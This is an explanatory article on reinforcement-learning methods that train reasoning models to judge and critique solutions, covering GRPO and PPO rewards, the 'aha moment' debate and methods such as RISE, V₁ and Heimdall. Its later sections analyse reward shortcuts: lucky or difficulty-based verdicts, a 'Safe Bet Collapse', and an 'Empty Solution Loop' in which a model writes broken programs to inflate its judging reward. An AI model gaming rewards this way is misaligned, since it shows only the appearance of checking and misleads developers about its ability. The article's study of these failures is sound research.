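# Training reasoning models to check solutions: verification and critique tasks in reinforcement learning

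## What self-checking is and why training on solving alone leaves it weak

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before giving a final answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with known answers, a program marks the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. In solving-only training, every prompt is a problem to solve. Some developers add prompts that show the model a finished solution and ask it to judge, criticise or repair it, hoping that this practice will help the model catch more of its own mistakes. The case for adding these prompts depends on solving-only training leaving that ability weak. There are theoretical and experimental reasons to think it does, at least in small models.

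### How RLVR rewards a solution

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 23 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 89. The model samples eight rollouts, each a complete response with its own chain of thought. Two end in the right answer, 805, and six end in wrong answers. The outcome checker, a rule-based program that holds the reference answer, gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0. For a programming task, it would run a set of tests instead. The reward depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its first reasoning models, used a reward of this kind for the model R1-Zero. It added a second reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, but placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained.

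The rewards then have to become instructions for changing the model. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It grades each rollout against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and A_i is the "advantage", which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability. In the example the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight had been correct, the advantages would be about +0.58 for correct rollouts and −1.73 for wrong ones, so the rarer outcome gets the larger adjustment per rollout. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, none is better or worse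 than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some recipes, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), therefore keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training gives the step that solved the problem no more credit than the filler text after it.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, compares the reward with the prediction of a second network instead of with the group's rewards. This network, the value model, predicts the response's final reward at each point in the response. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO with settings that make a token's advantage equal to the final reward minus the prediction at that token. PPO can therefore, in principle, treat parts of the same rollout differently. A correction made when failure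 looked likely gets a larger advantage than a remark made when success looked certain. How well this works depends on the value model, and training one takes a lot of compute, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives as the reason methods like GRPO are preferred. Both algorithms also clip their updates so that no single batch changes the model too much.

### Judging, checking and sounding like checking

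Researchers use "self-verification" to mean several different things, and treating evidence about one as evidence about another causes a good deal of confusion.

In stand-alone judging, the model reads a finished solution in a separate prompt and says whether it is correct. Given the problem above and a solution whose final answer is 828, the model should answer "incorrect", since 828 leaves a remainder of 27. Researchers can score this directly by comparing the verdict with a label.

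In-chain checking is checking that the model does without being asked while it solves a problem. For example, it gets 828 as its first candidate answer, divides by 89, finds that the remainder is wrong and goes back to look for the error. This step has no label, and it affects the outcome checker's result only through the final answer.

Verification-like wording, such as "wait", "let me verify" or "check again", may introduce a real check, a restatement of what the model has just written, or something else. In the remainder problem, which comes from a set of examples in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the model tries one multiple of 23 after another and writes an instruction to itself to increase the multiplier and "check again". This is an ordinary search, but a keyword counter records it as self-reflection. Liu and colleagues also had a language model classify responses, but it made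 mistakes too, so they counted a response only when both methods agreed.

A model's skill at checking solutions is separate from its tendency to check them. A model might judge solutions well when a prompt asks for a verdict but never check its work otherwise, or it might repeatedly write "let me double-check" in its chain of thought without catching its errors.

### What the solving reward pays for

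Under solving-only training a check has value only if it turns a wrong final answer into a right one. The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the chance that the first candidate answer is right, f the chance that a check repairs a wrong one, and b the chance that a check breaks a right one. Checking then changes the model's expected accuracy by

$$(1-p)f - pb$$

An idle check, one that never changes anything, has f and b both equal to zero. The model receives the same reward with or without it, so training puts no particular pressure on the model to drop the check or improve it. Because GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a rollout, it pushes up the probability of an idle "let me verify" in correct rollouts and pushes it down in wrong ones.

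The formula also shows why the incentive to check can fade as the model gets better at solving. Suppose a fairly poor checker repairs 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. If the model's first answers are right a quarter of the time, checking raises accuracy by almost 14 percentage points. If they are right nine times in ten, checking lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. The model could then improve by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones better, or by no longer acting on its checks, which is probably easier to learn. This is idealised, since real checks cluster on hard problems, where p is low, but it makes idle checking a natural outcome of training.

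The standard GRPO objective weakens the pressure against wasting tokens on useless checks when the answer is wrong, which is when that pressure is most needed. Liu and colleagues point out that the objective divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Correct answers are instead pushed towards brevity. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy. Part of the lengthening that people had taken for deeper reflection therefore seems to have come from the formula.

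### The generation-verification gap

For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, which was a good reason to hope that models would learn to check without being trained to. Finding 805, for example, takes a search or some modular arithmetic, while confirming that it fits takes two divisions. Showing that no smaller number fits takes more work. If a model can recognise right answers more reliably than it can produce them, it already has information that could improve its output.

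Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a quantity. Their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

where J(f) is the average accuracy of model f's solutions and J(f[w]) is the accuracy after the model's own verdicts have reweighted them. In the simplest case the reweighting just throws out the solutions that the model rejects. If the model accepts four of the eight rollouts above, the two right ones among them, accuracy among the survivors is 50% against 25% before, a gap of 25 points. A model that accepts everything has a gap of zero. That is not a far-fetched case: when Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the commonest score for every model was 10.

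They measured the gap on base models, which have only been pretrained, using 128 solutions per problem and one verdict per solution. The results did not support a general rule that models learn to check solutions without being trained to. On school and competition mathematics, almost no way of asking for a verdict produced a positive gap in the smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. On trivia questions, the gap stayed under one point at every model size, which makes sense because a model that lacks a fact can neither state it nor confirm it.

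Sudoku in its general form is hard to solve and easy to check, yet on four-by-four grids, surprisingly, only the largest models gained anything from checking their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved about 9% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it judged correct added 17 points. The 7-billion version solved 2% and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models see worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but not of sudoku. If so, models need training data on how to check a task, even when checking it is easy in theory.

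Two further findings matter for RLVR. First, the gap did not rise with solving accuracy, partly because a model that is right 99% of the time has only one percentage point left to gain. As a share of the room for improvement, the gap did grow with pretraining compute under some forms of verdict. Second, for a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the model writing the solutions got stronger, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. So as a model gets better at solving, its solutions become harder to judge.

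### The "aha moment" and its critics

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, seemed to show that a model trained only to solve problems would learn to check its work without being trained to. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Its responses grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one response printed in the paper, the model stopped to re-evaluate its working and announced an "aha moment". The authors interpreted this as a new skill emerging spontaneously.

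Within weeks, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts by testing several families of base model, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 competition problems. Every family except Llama 3 produced phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". In one Qwen model's responses, some reflections confirmed a right answer or fixed a wrong one, but others changed a right answer to a wrong one or looped without reaching any answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues called the unhelpful kind superficial self-reflection. In a smaller Qwen model, most reflection phrases occurred in responses that ended in a wrong answer.

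That last count is weaker evidence than it looks, since hard problems probably lead to both more reflection and more errors. In the group's March follow-up, Liu and colleagues controlled for difficulty by sampling 100 R1-Zero responses per question and comparing those that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. They also found that "Aha" and "wait" already appeared in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero.

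Training on solving alone may still improve checking, as Liu and colleagues argue in the February post. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target and usually needs several tries. After an early phase in which the model mainly learned to format its answers, it began to retry more and its reward rose. They concluded that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. Countdown is a favourable case, though, because first attempts mostly fail and a failed attempt is obvious once the arithmetic is done. In the terms used above, p is low and f is easy to raise.

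Later work has mostly continued to place the origin of reflection before reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where "wait" comes from, lists several studies that find it in pretrained models. It also cites a report of self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter model, but notes that the report omits how often the base model itself produces the marker. Harmful reflection has also persisted. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on solving alone and described frequent "Oops Moments", in which the model reached the right result and then abandoned it after reflecting.

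### Solving improves and self-judgement does not

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model only to solve problems also improves its ability to judge answers as a separate task, whereas the aha debate was about words and checks within the reasoning chain. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight, and tracked how accurately it judged its own answers to the same set of tasks. Solving accuracy rose over the run, but judging accuracy did not.

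One could object that the target was moving. The solutions under judgement came from a model that kept improving, and Song and colleagues had found that better solvers make less detectable errors, so a flat curve could hide a judge that was in fact getting sharper. A second test removes the problem. Chen and colleagues had each model judge the same fixed collection of solutions, which a different model had written, before and after solving-only training:

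| Model | Verdicts correct before (%) | Verdicts correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.58 | 45.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.82 | 55.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.46 | 68.84 |

Training on solving left the smallest model's verification roughly unchanged and made the middle model's worse. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than four points, nearly as much as it gained from direct training on verification, which doesn't fit well with the paper's broad statement that better solving fails to bring better verification. Three models are too few to show a trend with size, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of larger models, and of tasks outside mathematics, among their limitations. The asymmetry may not hold at the scale of current frontier systems.

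Majority voting samples many answers to a problem and picks the most common one. Chen and colleagues let the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers influence the vote. After solving-only training, this lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH500 (from 54.2% to 53.0%) and Minerva (from 15.8% to 13.6%) and barely changed it on two others. The verdicts were about as unhelpful before training. *Trust, But Verify* had earlier reported a similar weakness under PPO. Its solving-only model of the same size matched the correct score for its own solutions only 26.8% of the time, though the score had three possible values, so 50% is not the right baseline.

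If training a model only to solve problems improves its judgement less than its solving, the obvious remedy is to train it to judge solutions as well. But this training rewards verdicts on finished solutions, given when a prompt asks for them. The checks that matter to users happen unprompted in the middle of a chain of thought, and the outcome checker still grades only the final answer. Does the skill transfer, so that the model catches more of its own errors and changes fewer right answers to wrong ones, or does the model mainly learn to write more text that sounds like checking?

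## Building verification prompts and scoring the verdicts

A verification task needs a problem, a solution and a label that marks the solution as correct or incorrect. Training a model only to solve problems already produces all three at every step, so developers can put the scored solutions into new prompts, ask the model for verdicts, and use the existing scores as the answer key. Several choices in this procedure affect whether the model earns its reward by examining the solution or in some easier way.

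### A training step in RISE

RISE (Reinforcing Reasoning with Self-Verification) adds very little to ordinary RLVR, which makes it a good case to follow in detail. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Trust, But Verify* in May 2025 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. Each training step goes like this:

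1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, 8,192 in all.
2. The outcome checker scores every solution. A final answer that stands in the required box and matches the reference scores 1, a boxed answer that doesn't match scores −0.5, and a solution with no boxed answer scores −1.
3. The training program picks 128 of the solutions and places each one, with its problem, in a fixed template. The template states the three scoring rules and asks for a brief analysis followed by a rating in a box.
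4. The score from step 2 becomes the reference answer for the new prompt.
5. The model writes eight critiques for each prompt, 1,024 in all. The outcome checker compares each rating with the reference and applies the same values: 1 for a match, −0.5 for a mismatch and −1 for a missing box.
6. PPO updates the model on the solutions and the critiques together.

The answer to the earlier remainder problem is 805, so a solution that gives 828 scores −0.5, and that score becomes the correct rating for the solution. A critique earns a reward of 1 if it ends with a rating of −0.5, and −0.5 if it ends with a rating of 1.

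Both tasks share one value model, which must estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed and how likely a partial critique is to end in the right rating. The value model is the only part of the method that depends on PPO, so any algorithm that needs only a reward for each response could replace PPO.

The label takes no extra work to produce because the template repeats the outcome checker's rules, but it is as narrow as those rules. A solution that guesses 805 without explaining why no smaller number works still scores 1. A critique that points out this gap and rates the solution as incorrect loses the reward, even though its analysis is sound. To avoid this conflict, Shi and Jin (2025) ask Heimdall, a model they trained only to judge, whether the final answer is correct.

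Developers also have to decide how much of the solution to show the judge. RISE caps responses at 3,000 tokens, so a whole response fits easily into the template. The chains of thought of larger reasoning models can be far longer, so Shi and Jin cut the thinking section and kept only the closing summary, which was sometimes a single sentence. If the summary contains no steps, the judge can't look for a faulty one and can only test the answer or solve the problem again.

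### Where the model gives its verdict

In RISE, the model gives its verdict in response to a separate prompt, outside the exchange that produced the solution. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model alternates between solving and verifying over several turns of the same exchange. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method for models that handle both images and text, in which the model gives an answer and then, in the same response, a score from 0 to 1 for its accuracy. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also combines answering and verifying in a single reinforcement learning process.

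Asking for the verdict in the same conversation is closer to in-chain checking, because the model's earlier work is still in its context. It is also quicker in use, since one response supplies both the answer and the score. But the model may learn to score how smoothly the solving went instead of whether the answer is right. A chain of thought full of abandoned attempts probably ends in a wrong answer more often than a direct one, so the model could learn to score by that pattern without checking the answer.

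Putting the answer and its score in a single response also complicates the update. Standard GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, but when a wrong answer is followed by an accurate low score, the update should discourage the answer and encourage the score. The phrase "advantage decoupled" in the vision-language paper's title appears to refer to treating the two separately.

Separate verification prompts avoid that difficulty and let developers choose which solutions to show, drop useless ones and balance the number of right and wrong solutions. If every response instead includes a verdict on its own solution, that balance depends on what the solver produces.

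### One solution or two

*V₁* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are poorly suited to scoring solutions one at a time because they have no fixed scale to score them on. In one example, a model wrote 16 programs for a problem. Only four were correct, but the model gave 12 of them full marks, and from those 12 it selected one that was too slow to handle large inputs. Song and colleagues had already found that base models' scores also cluster at the top of the scale.

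The V₁ training method therefore shows the model two solutions to the same problem. The model gives each a score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to a value v between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\left(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\right)\left(1 - |v_i - y_i|\right)$$

The indicator, written as a bold 1, equals one when the score lies within 0.2 of the truth and zero otherwise. Suppose solution A is correct and gets 0.9, while solution B is incorrect and gets 0.3. The score for A contributes 0.9. The score for B is correctly below 0.5 but more than 0.2 from the truth, so it contributes nothing, and the reward is 0.45.

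To test the format, Singh and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems, one with pairs of solutions and one with single solutions. Each model then wrote 16 programs per problem and used its own scores to choose one. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench-v5, the model that compared pairs chose a correct program for 53.9% of problems, against 47.4% for the model that scored programs singly. The comparison is not quite even, because the first model made 32 comparisons per problem and the second made only 16 judgements. But comparing pairs also did better when the original model was tested with an equal budget of 64 calls per problem for writing and judging. It averaged about 45% across programming benchmarks by comparing pairs and about 33% by scoring programs singly.

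Judging solutions in pairs suits choosing among many finished solutions. Inside a chain of thought, the model usually has one candidate answer and must decide whether to trust it, which looks more like the single-solution task. The V₁ reward is still somewhat relevant to that decision because it compares each solution's score with whether that solution is correct, whereas a reward for naming the better solution would not.

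### Whose solutions the model judges

RISE always uses on-policy solutions, so the solutions the model judges change as it learns. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues built an offline version that added a fixed set of verification prompts to the training set, using solutions from the final checkpoint of a solving-only run. They kept the share of verification prompts and the batch size the same. The offline models solved problems about as well as the online ones but were significantly less accurate at verifying their own solutions.

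The obvious explanation is that the offline model practised on another model's mistakes and then had to find its own. Repetition could also be responsible. Training passed over the data 12 times, so the offline model probably saw the same labelled solutions repeatedly and could have memorised some of them, whereas the online model got fresh solutions on every pass. The experiment does not separate these effects.

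Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using offline solutions from the model before training. With on-policy pairs, the model chose a correct program more often on all three programming benchmarks. In both experiments, on-policy solutions produced a better judge, even though the offline solutions came from opposite ends of training.

In the RISE experiment, the online model judged its own work more accurately than the other model, but the two scored the same on solving problems. If accurate stand-alone judging directly improved solving, the online model should have scored higher on that too.

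*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* starts from the finding that general reward models, which are separate networks that score responses, add little when they guide a model further trained on a specific kind of reasoning. The paper attributes this to another mismatch, between that model's solutions and those the reward model handles well.

Other groups nevertheless prepare their solutions in advance, which is simpler. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to critique programs written by a different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Although larger, that model solved only 32.2% of the training problems on the first attempt, while the 4-billion-parameter model solved 43.7% in its thinking mode. Ruan and colleagues cite this as evidence that their method does not work by copying a stronger teacher.

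Heimdall provides some evidence that a strong judge can accurately assess solutions from models not represented in its training data. Shi and Jin trained it on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and it then judged AIME 2025 solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 90% accuracy. That was close to its accuracy on solutions from the model that supplied its training data. Offline data may therefore do the most harm when the model or the fixed collection is small, though no experiment here compares the two approaches at Heimdall's scale.

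### When the label is wrong

In mathematics, the label's accuracy depends on the reference answer. Shi and Jin had Heimdall judge 8,192 synthetic problems with solutions from NuminaMath, a large public dataset, eight times each. It rejected nearly half of them with high confidence. The researchers checked ten of the pairs that Heimdall had rejected all eight times and agreed with every rejection. This small sample came from the most suspicious group, so it doesn't confirm the overall figure, but it shows that such datasets can contain wrong answers. When a reference answer is wrong, the outcome checker marks correct solutions as incorrect, and those wrong labels carry over into the verification task.

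Labels for code depend on tests, which often miss errors. Ruan and colleagues started with a dataset averaging 87 tests per problem, some so long that running them slowed training. They discarded every test longer than 200 tokens and kept at most 30 per problem, reducing the average to 24. They labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some correct programs still timed out.

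This threshold accepts correct programs that a slow test would have failed, but it also accepts some incorrect ones. A program can fail five of 30 tests and still count as correct, even if all five failures come from a real bug in an unusual case. Short tests are also bad at exposing programs that are too slow for large inputs, which is the fault the model missed in the V₁ example. A judge that spots either fault and correctly answers "incorrect" may therefore get no reward.

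For solving tasks, *Critique-Coder* sets the reward equal to the share of tests passed. A program that passes 70% of its tests therefore earns 0.7 as a solution, but counts as incorrect when it is the program being checked in a verification task.

Under GRPO, a wrong label can do more harm as the judge gets better. The worst case is a judge that is nearly always right, because its rare mistake is strongly reinforced. If a buggy program is labeled "correct" and seven of eight critiques find the bug, the reward goes to the one that missed it. That critique gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the accurate ones gets −0.38. If all eight find the bug, they all earn zero and don't affect the update.

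### Choosing solutions that teach judging

Most methods use only some of the solutions that the model writes. Chen and colleagues sample eight solutions to each of 128 problems and reduce the 1,024 results to 128 verification prompts. They first remove responses that are malformed, excessively long, or lack a single final answer. They then drop every problem that the model failed on all eight attempts, because it is probably too hard for the model and would teach little about verification. They select equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from those that remain, drawing on many different problems so that a few don't dominate.

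Having equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions matters because the solver's output can be lopsided. If 3% of its solutions are correct, a judge that always answers "incorrect" is right 97% of the time without checking anything. In a balanced batch, that judge is right only 50% of the time.

Balancing also changes how training shifts a judge that cannot yet tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Under GRPO, each solution pushes the judge towards the verdict that is right for that solution. In a balanced batch these pushes cancel on average, so the judge can improve its reward only by telling the solutions apart. In the lopsided batch, nearly all the pushes are towards "incorrect". Once the judge always gives that verdict, all eight critiques of any solution earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal to correct the judge.

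Liu and colleagues do not mention balancing correct and incorrect solutions in RISE, and their smallest model solved only 2.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark before training. They found that the verification reward rose faster than the solving reward and took this as a sign that checking is easier to learn than solving. That may be true, but part of the early rise could come from the model learning to give the most common rating. RISE also keeps solutions with no boxed answer, which a model can rate correctly by noticing that the box is missing.

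Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions does not remove every shortcut. Shi and Jin point out that a judge can learn to recognise hard problems instead of wrong solutions. For example, a solver might write eight solutions to each of 100 problems, getting all eight right on 30 problems, none right on another 30, and four right on each of the other 40. Half of the 800 solutions are correct, but a judge that recognises which problems are easy and which are hard can still classify 640 of them (80%) correctly without seeing the solutions.

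Shi and Jin therefore drop problems that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong. In the example, only the middle 40 problems remain, and knowing their difficulty no longer helps. Without this filter, accuracy fell behind, and the gap grew as training continued. With it, Heimdall's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, though Shi and Jin also used those problems to choose the best checkpoint.

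Chen and colleagues drop only the problems that the model never solves. With the same 100 problems, a judge could still use the shortcut. After random balancing, most of the correct solutions would come from the easy problems and all of the incorrect ones from the middle group. A judge could label solutions to easy problems "correct" and the rest "incorrect", and again be right 80% of the time. Difficulty is harder to recognise in real problems, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. A V₁ pair with one correct and one incorrect solution prevents this shortcut, because both solutions answer the same question.

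### Turning verdicts into updates

After the outcome checker compares the verdicts with the labels, the update works the same way as it does for solving. If six of eight critiques rightly call the 828 solution incorrect, GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of about +0.58, just as it would for six correct solutions out of eight, and gives the two mistaken critiques −1.73 each. If all eight critiques are right, every advantage is zero.

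A judge therefore stops learning from errors it reliably catches, which wastes compute but does little harm. It also learns nothing when all eight critiques miss the error in a convincing wrong solution, even though it most needs practice on these errors. More critiques per solution would raise the chance that at least one identifies the error.

The methods differ in the rewards they attach to a verdict:

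| Source | Solutions to judge | Form of the verdict | Reward | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The model's own, on-policy | Rating of 1, −0.5 or −1 | 1 for a match, −0.5 for a mismatch, −1 for no box | PPO |
| Chen and colleagues | The model's own, on-policy | Correct or incorrect | Depends on a match with the label | GRPO |
| Singh and colleagues | The model's own, on-policy, in pairs | Score from 1 to 10 for each solution | 0 to 1, with nothing for scores more than 0.2 from the truth | GRPO variant |
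| Ruan and colleagues | Another model's, prepared in advance | True or False | 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch or no verdict | GRPO |
| Shi and Jin | A reasoning model's, prepared in advance | 1 or 0 | 1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch | PPO |

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if a group contains only matches and mismatches, rewards of 1 and 0, 1 and −0.5, or 1 and −1 all produce the same advantages. In the first phase of their training, Ruan and colleagues multiplied the reward for verdicts by 0.8 so that it would not dominate the reward for solving. Standard GRPO cancels this factor too, so it has an effect only in a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

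Under PPO, the reward values affect the advantages. RISE gives 1 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch, so six matches and two mismatches average 0.625. If the value model predicts that average, a match gets an advantage of +0.375 and a mismatch gets −1.125.

Singh and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation and build their groups differently. They sample one response per pair of solutions and compare its reward with the average over many pairs. This covers more solutions for the same compute, but a response can score above the average because its pair was easy. Sampling eight critiques of one solution avoids this problem because the difficulty is the same for all eight.

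### Lucky verdicts

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is easy to guess. Suppose a judge works out the right verdict in 40% of cases and tosses a coin in the other 60%. The coin is right half the time, so the judge is right in 40% + 30% = 70% of cases. About 43% of the rewarded critiques (30 of every 70) therefore reach the right verdict by luck. They might contain only vague complaints or a confident restatement of the solution, but the training update reinforces them just as it does the sound ones.

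When some of the eight critiques correctly work out whether a solution is right, they earn more reward on average than guesses do. Guessing does damage mainly on solutions that the judge can't yet assess. All eight critiques are then guesses, about half of them happen to be right, and training raises the probability of whatever text those contain. If a solution is persuasive but wrong, a real attempt to check it may even earn less reward on average than an empty critique with a random verdict, because working through the solution step by step can lead the judge to accept it.

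A judge can reach the right verdict by luck without appearing to guess. *S²R* (2025), a method for teaching models to verify and correct themselves, reports that existing models tend to verify by solving the problem again and comparing answers. Suppose such a judge solves the remainder problem again and gets 782, which is also wrong. Because 782 differs from 828, it calls the solution incorrect and earns the reward. If its own answers are right 40% of the time and its wrong answers rarely match the solver's, it will reject nearly every wrong solution and accept 40% of the right ones. Its accuracy on a balanced batch is again 70%, but about 43% of the rewarded verdicts rest on a wrong calculation.

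For its training examples, *S²R* sought "confirmative" verification, which tests the answer in a different way. It prompted existing models to check the answer without solving the problem again, then used another language model to filter out invalid results. For 828, this would mean a single division by 89. Heimdall learned to do something similar alongside its step-by-step checking. In one example, it took a general formula from a solution and tested it on a particular term of the sequence.

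A reward for the verdict alone does not distinguish between these approaches. Liu and colleagues print their 7-billion-parameter model's critique of a geometry solution. It lists four faults, including a misapplied theorem and a wrongly calculated length, and rates the solution −0.5, but it does not give the correct length or show where the calculation went wrong. The faults may be real, but the reward would be the same if they were not. One way to address this is to score the critique itself, as some methods do for tasks without an answer key.

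Solving problems with numeric answers suffers much less from luck. In general, if a model finds the truth with probability t and its guesses succeed with probability g, the lucky share of its rewarded responses is

$$\frac{(1-t)\,g}{t + (1-t)\,g}$$

A blind guess at a verdict in a balanced batch is right half the time, so g is 0.5. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so g for a blind guess is 0.001. With t still at 40%, only about 0.15% of the rewarded solutions would be lucky. Real guesses are better informed, and faulty reasoning can still produce the right number, but even if one guess in 20 succeeded, the lucky share would be only 7%.

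RISE's three possible ratings offer little extra protection against guessing. A missing box is easy to spot, so the judge still chooses between two ratings for any solution with a boxed answer. Imbalanced labels raise g further. If 3% of the solutions are correct, an empty critique that always ends in "incorrect" succeeds 97% of the time.

### Two ways for joint training to collapse

Singh and colleagues name two failures that can arise when one model learns to solve and judge at the same time. In one, which they call "Safe Bet Collapse", the model learned to give every solution a middling score, which is never badly wrong but doesn't show which solution is better. This happened when they left the 0.2 threshold out of their reward. In their single-solution version, leaving it out also made solving performance collapse.

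Without the threshold, a score of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5. A judge with no idea whether the solution is correct earns the same on average by choosing 0 or 1 at random, and a judge with any real information does better by choosing the more likely of the two. Average reward alone therefore doesn't explain why a judge would favor middling scores. It probably favors them because the reward is steady, without the large penalties that confident mistakes bring early in training.

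The threshold removes this safe option by giving no reward for scores between 0.2 and 0.8. But it also encourages judges to guess confidently when they are unsure. A judge that gives a solution a 60% chance of being correct does best by scoring it 1, just as a judge that is certain would. An uninformed judge now gets no reward for admitting doubt and an average of 0.5 for a confident guess.

Singh and colleagues call the other failure the "Empty Solution Loop". If the training pairs can contain two incorrect solutions, the model may start writing empty or obviously broken programs. These are easy to judge correctly, so verdict rewards rise while solving gets worse. The verdict rewards probably harm solving indirectly, because they adjust the text of the judgement and not the program in the prompt. Once every attempt at a problem is empty, every solving reward is zero and GRPO gives no signal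 towards better programs, while the high verdict rewards keep training going in the wrong direction.

They address this by training only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution, so a model that writes only broken programs gets no verification practice and no reward from it. Ruan and colleagues discard empty programs, and Chen and colleagues discard malformed responses, which should prevent the crudest forms of the loop in single-solution training too.

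The pairing rule skews the labels towards "correct". A judge that gives both solutions full marks scores 0.5 on a mixed pair and 1 on a pair of correct solutions, while a judge that rejects both scores 0.5 and 0. The model also gets no practice at recognising when both solutions are wrong, which is common on hard problems. In one of the paper's programming examples, only one of 16 programs is correct, so seven in every eight possible pairs contain two wrong programs.

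## Combining judging with solving: how much, in what order, at what cost

A developer with working verification prompts still has to decide how much of the training to devote to them. Every critique takes compute that could have gone to another attempt at a problem, so judging practice improves solving only if it teaches the model more than the solving practice it replaces. Accurate verdicts may also be worth the compute in themselves. The reported gains in solving are mostly one or two percentage points, which is small enough for flaws in a comparison to change the result.

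### How much judging to add

To test how much judging to include, Ruan and colleagues turned 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of a fixed set of about 23,000 programming problems into critique prompts, then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each mix for one pass. Because the set was fixed, each added critique prompt replaced a problem to solve. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on each programming benchmark.

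| Share of critique prompts | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 |

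The model trained with critiques as 20% of its prompts beat solving-only training by 1.5 points, despite having less practice at solving. The same share raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 49.8% to 51.5%. The case for 20% over 50% is weaker, because most of the difference comes from LiveCodeBench v5, which Ruan and colleagues also used to choose which checkpoint to keep. Without that benchmark, the averages are 44.3% with 20% critiques and 43.8% with 50%.

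RISE adds verification prompts to a full batch of problems instead of replacing any. Liu and colleagues set the number of verification prompts at 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the number of problems. These percentages have a different base from those in the table. At 100%, half of all prompts are verification prompts, and at the default of 12.5%, one in nine is. As the share grew, solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again, while verification accuracy kept improving.

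Making judging half of the training did no obvious harm in RISE, where the model kept all its solving practice. In the programming experiment, the same share halved the solving practice, and the model lost part of its gain. Large shares of judging may therefore do harm mainly by reducing solving practice, though the two experiments also differ in subject, starting model and algorithm.

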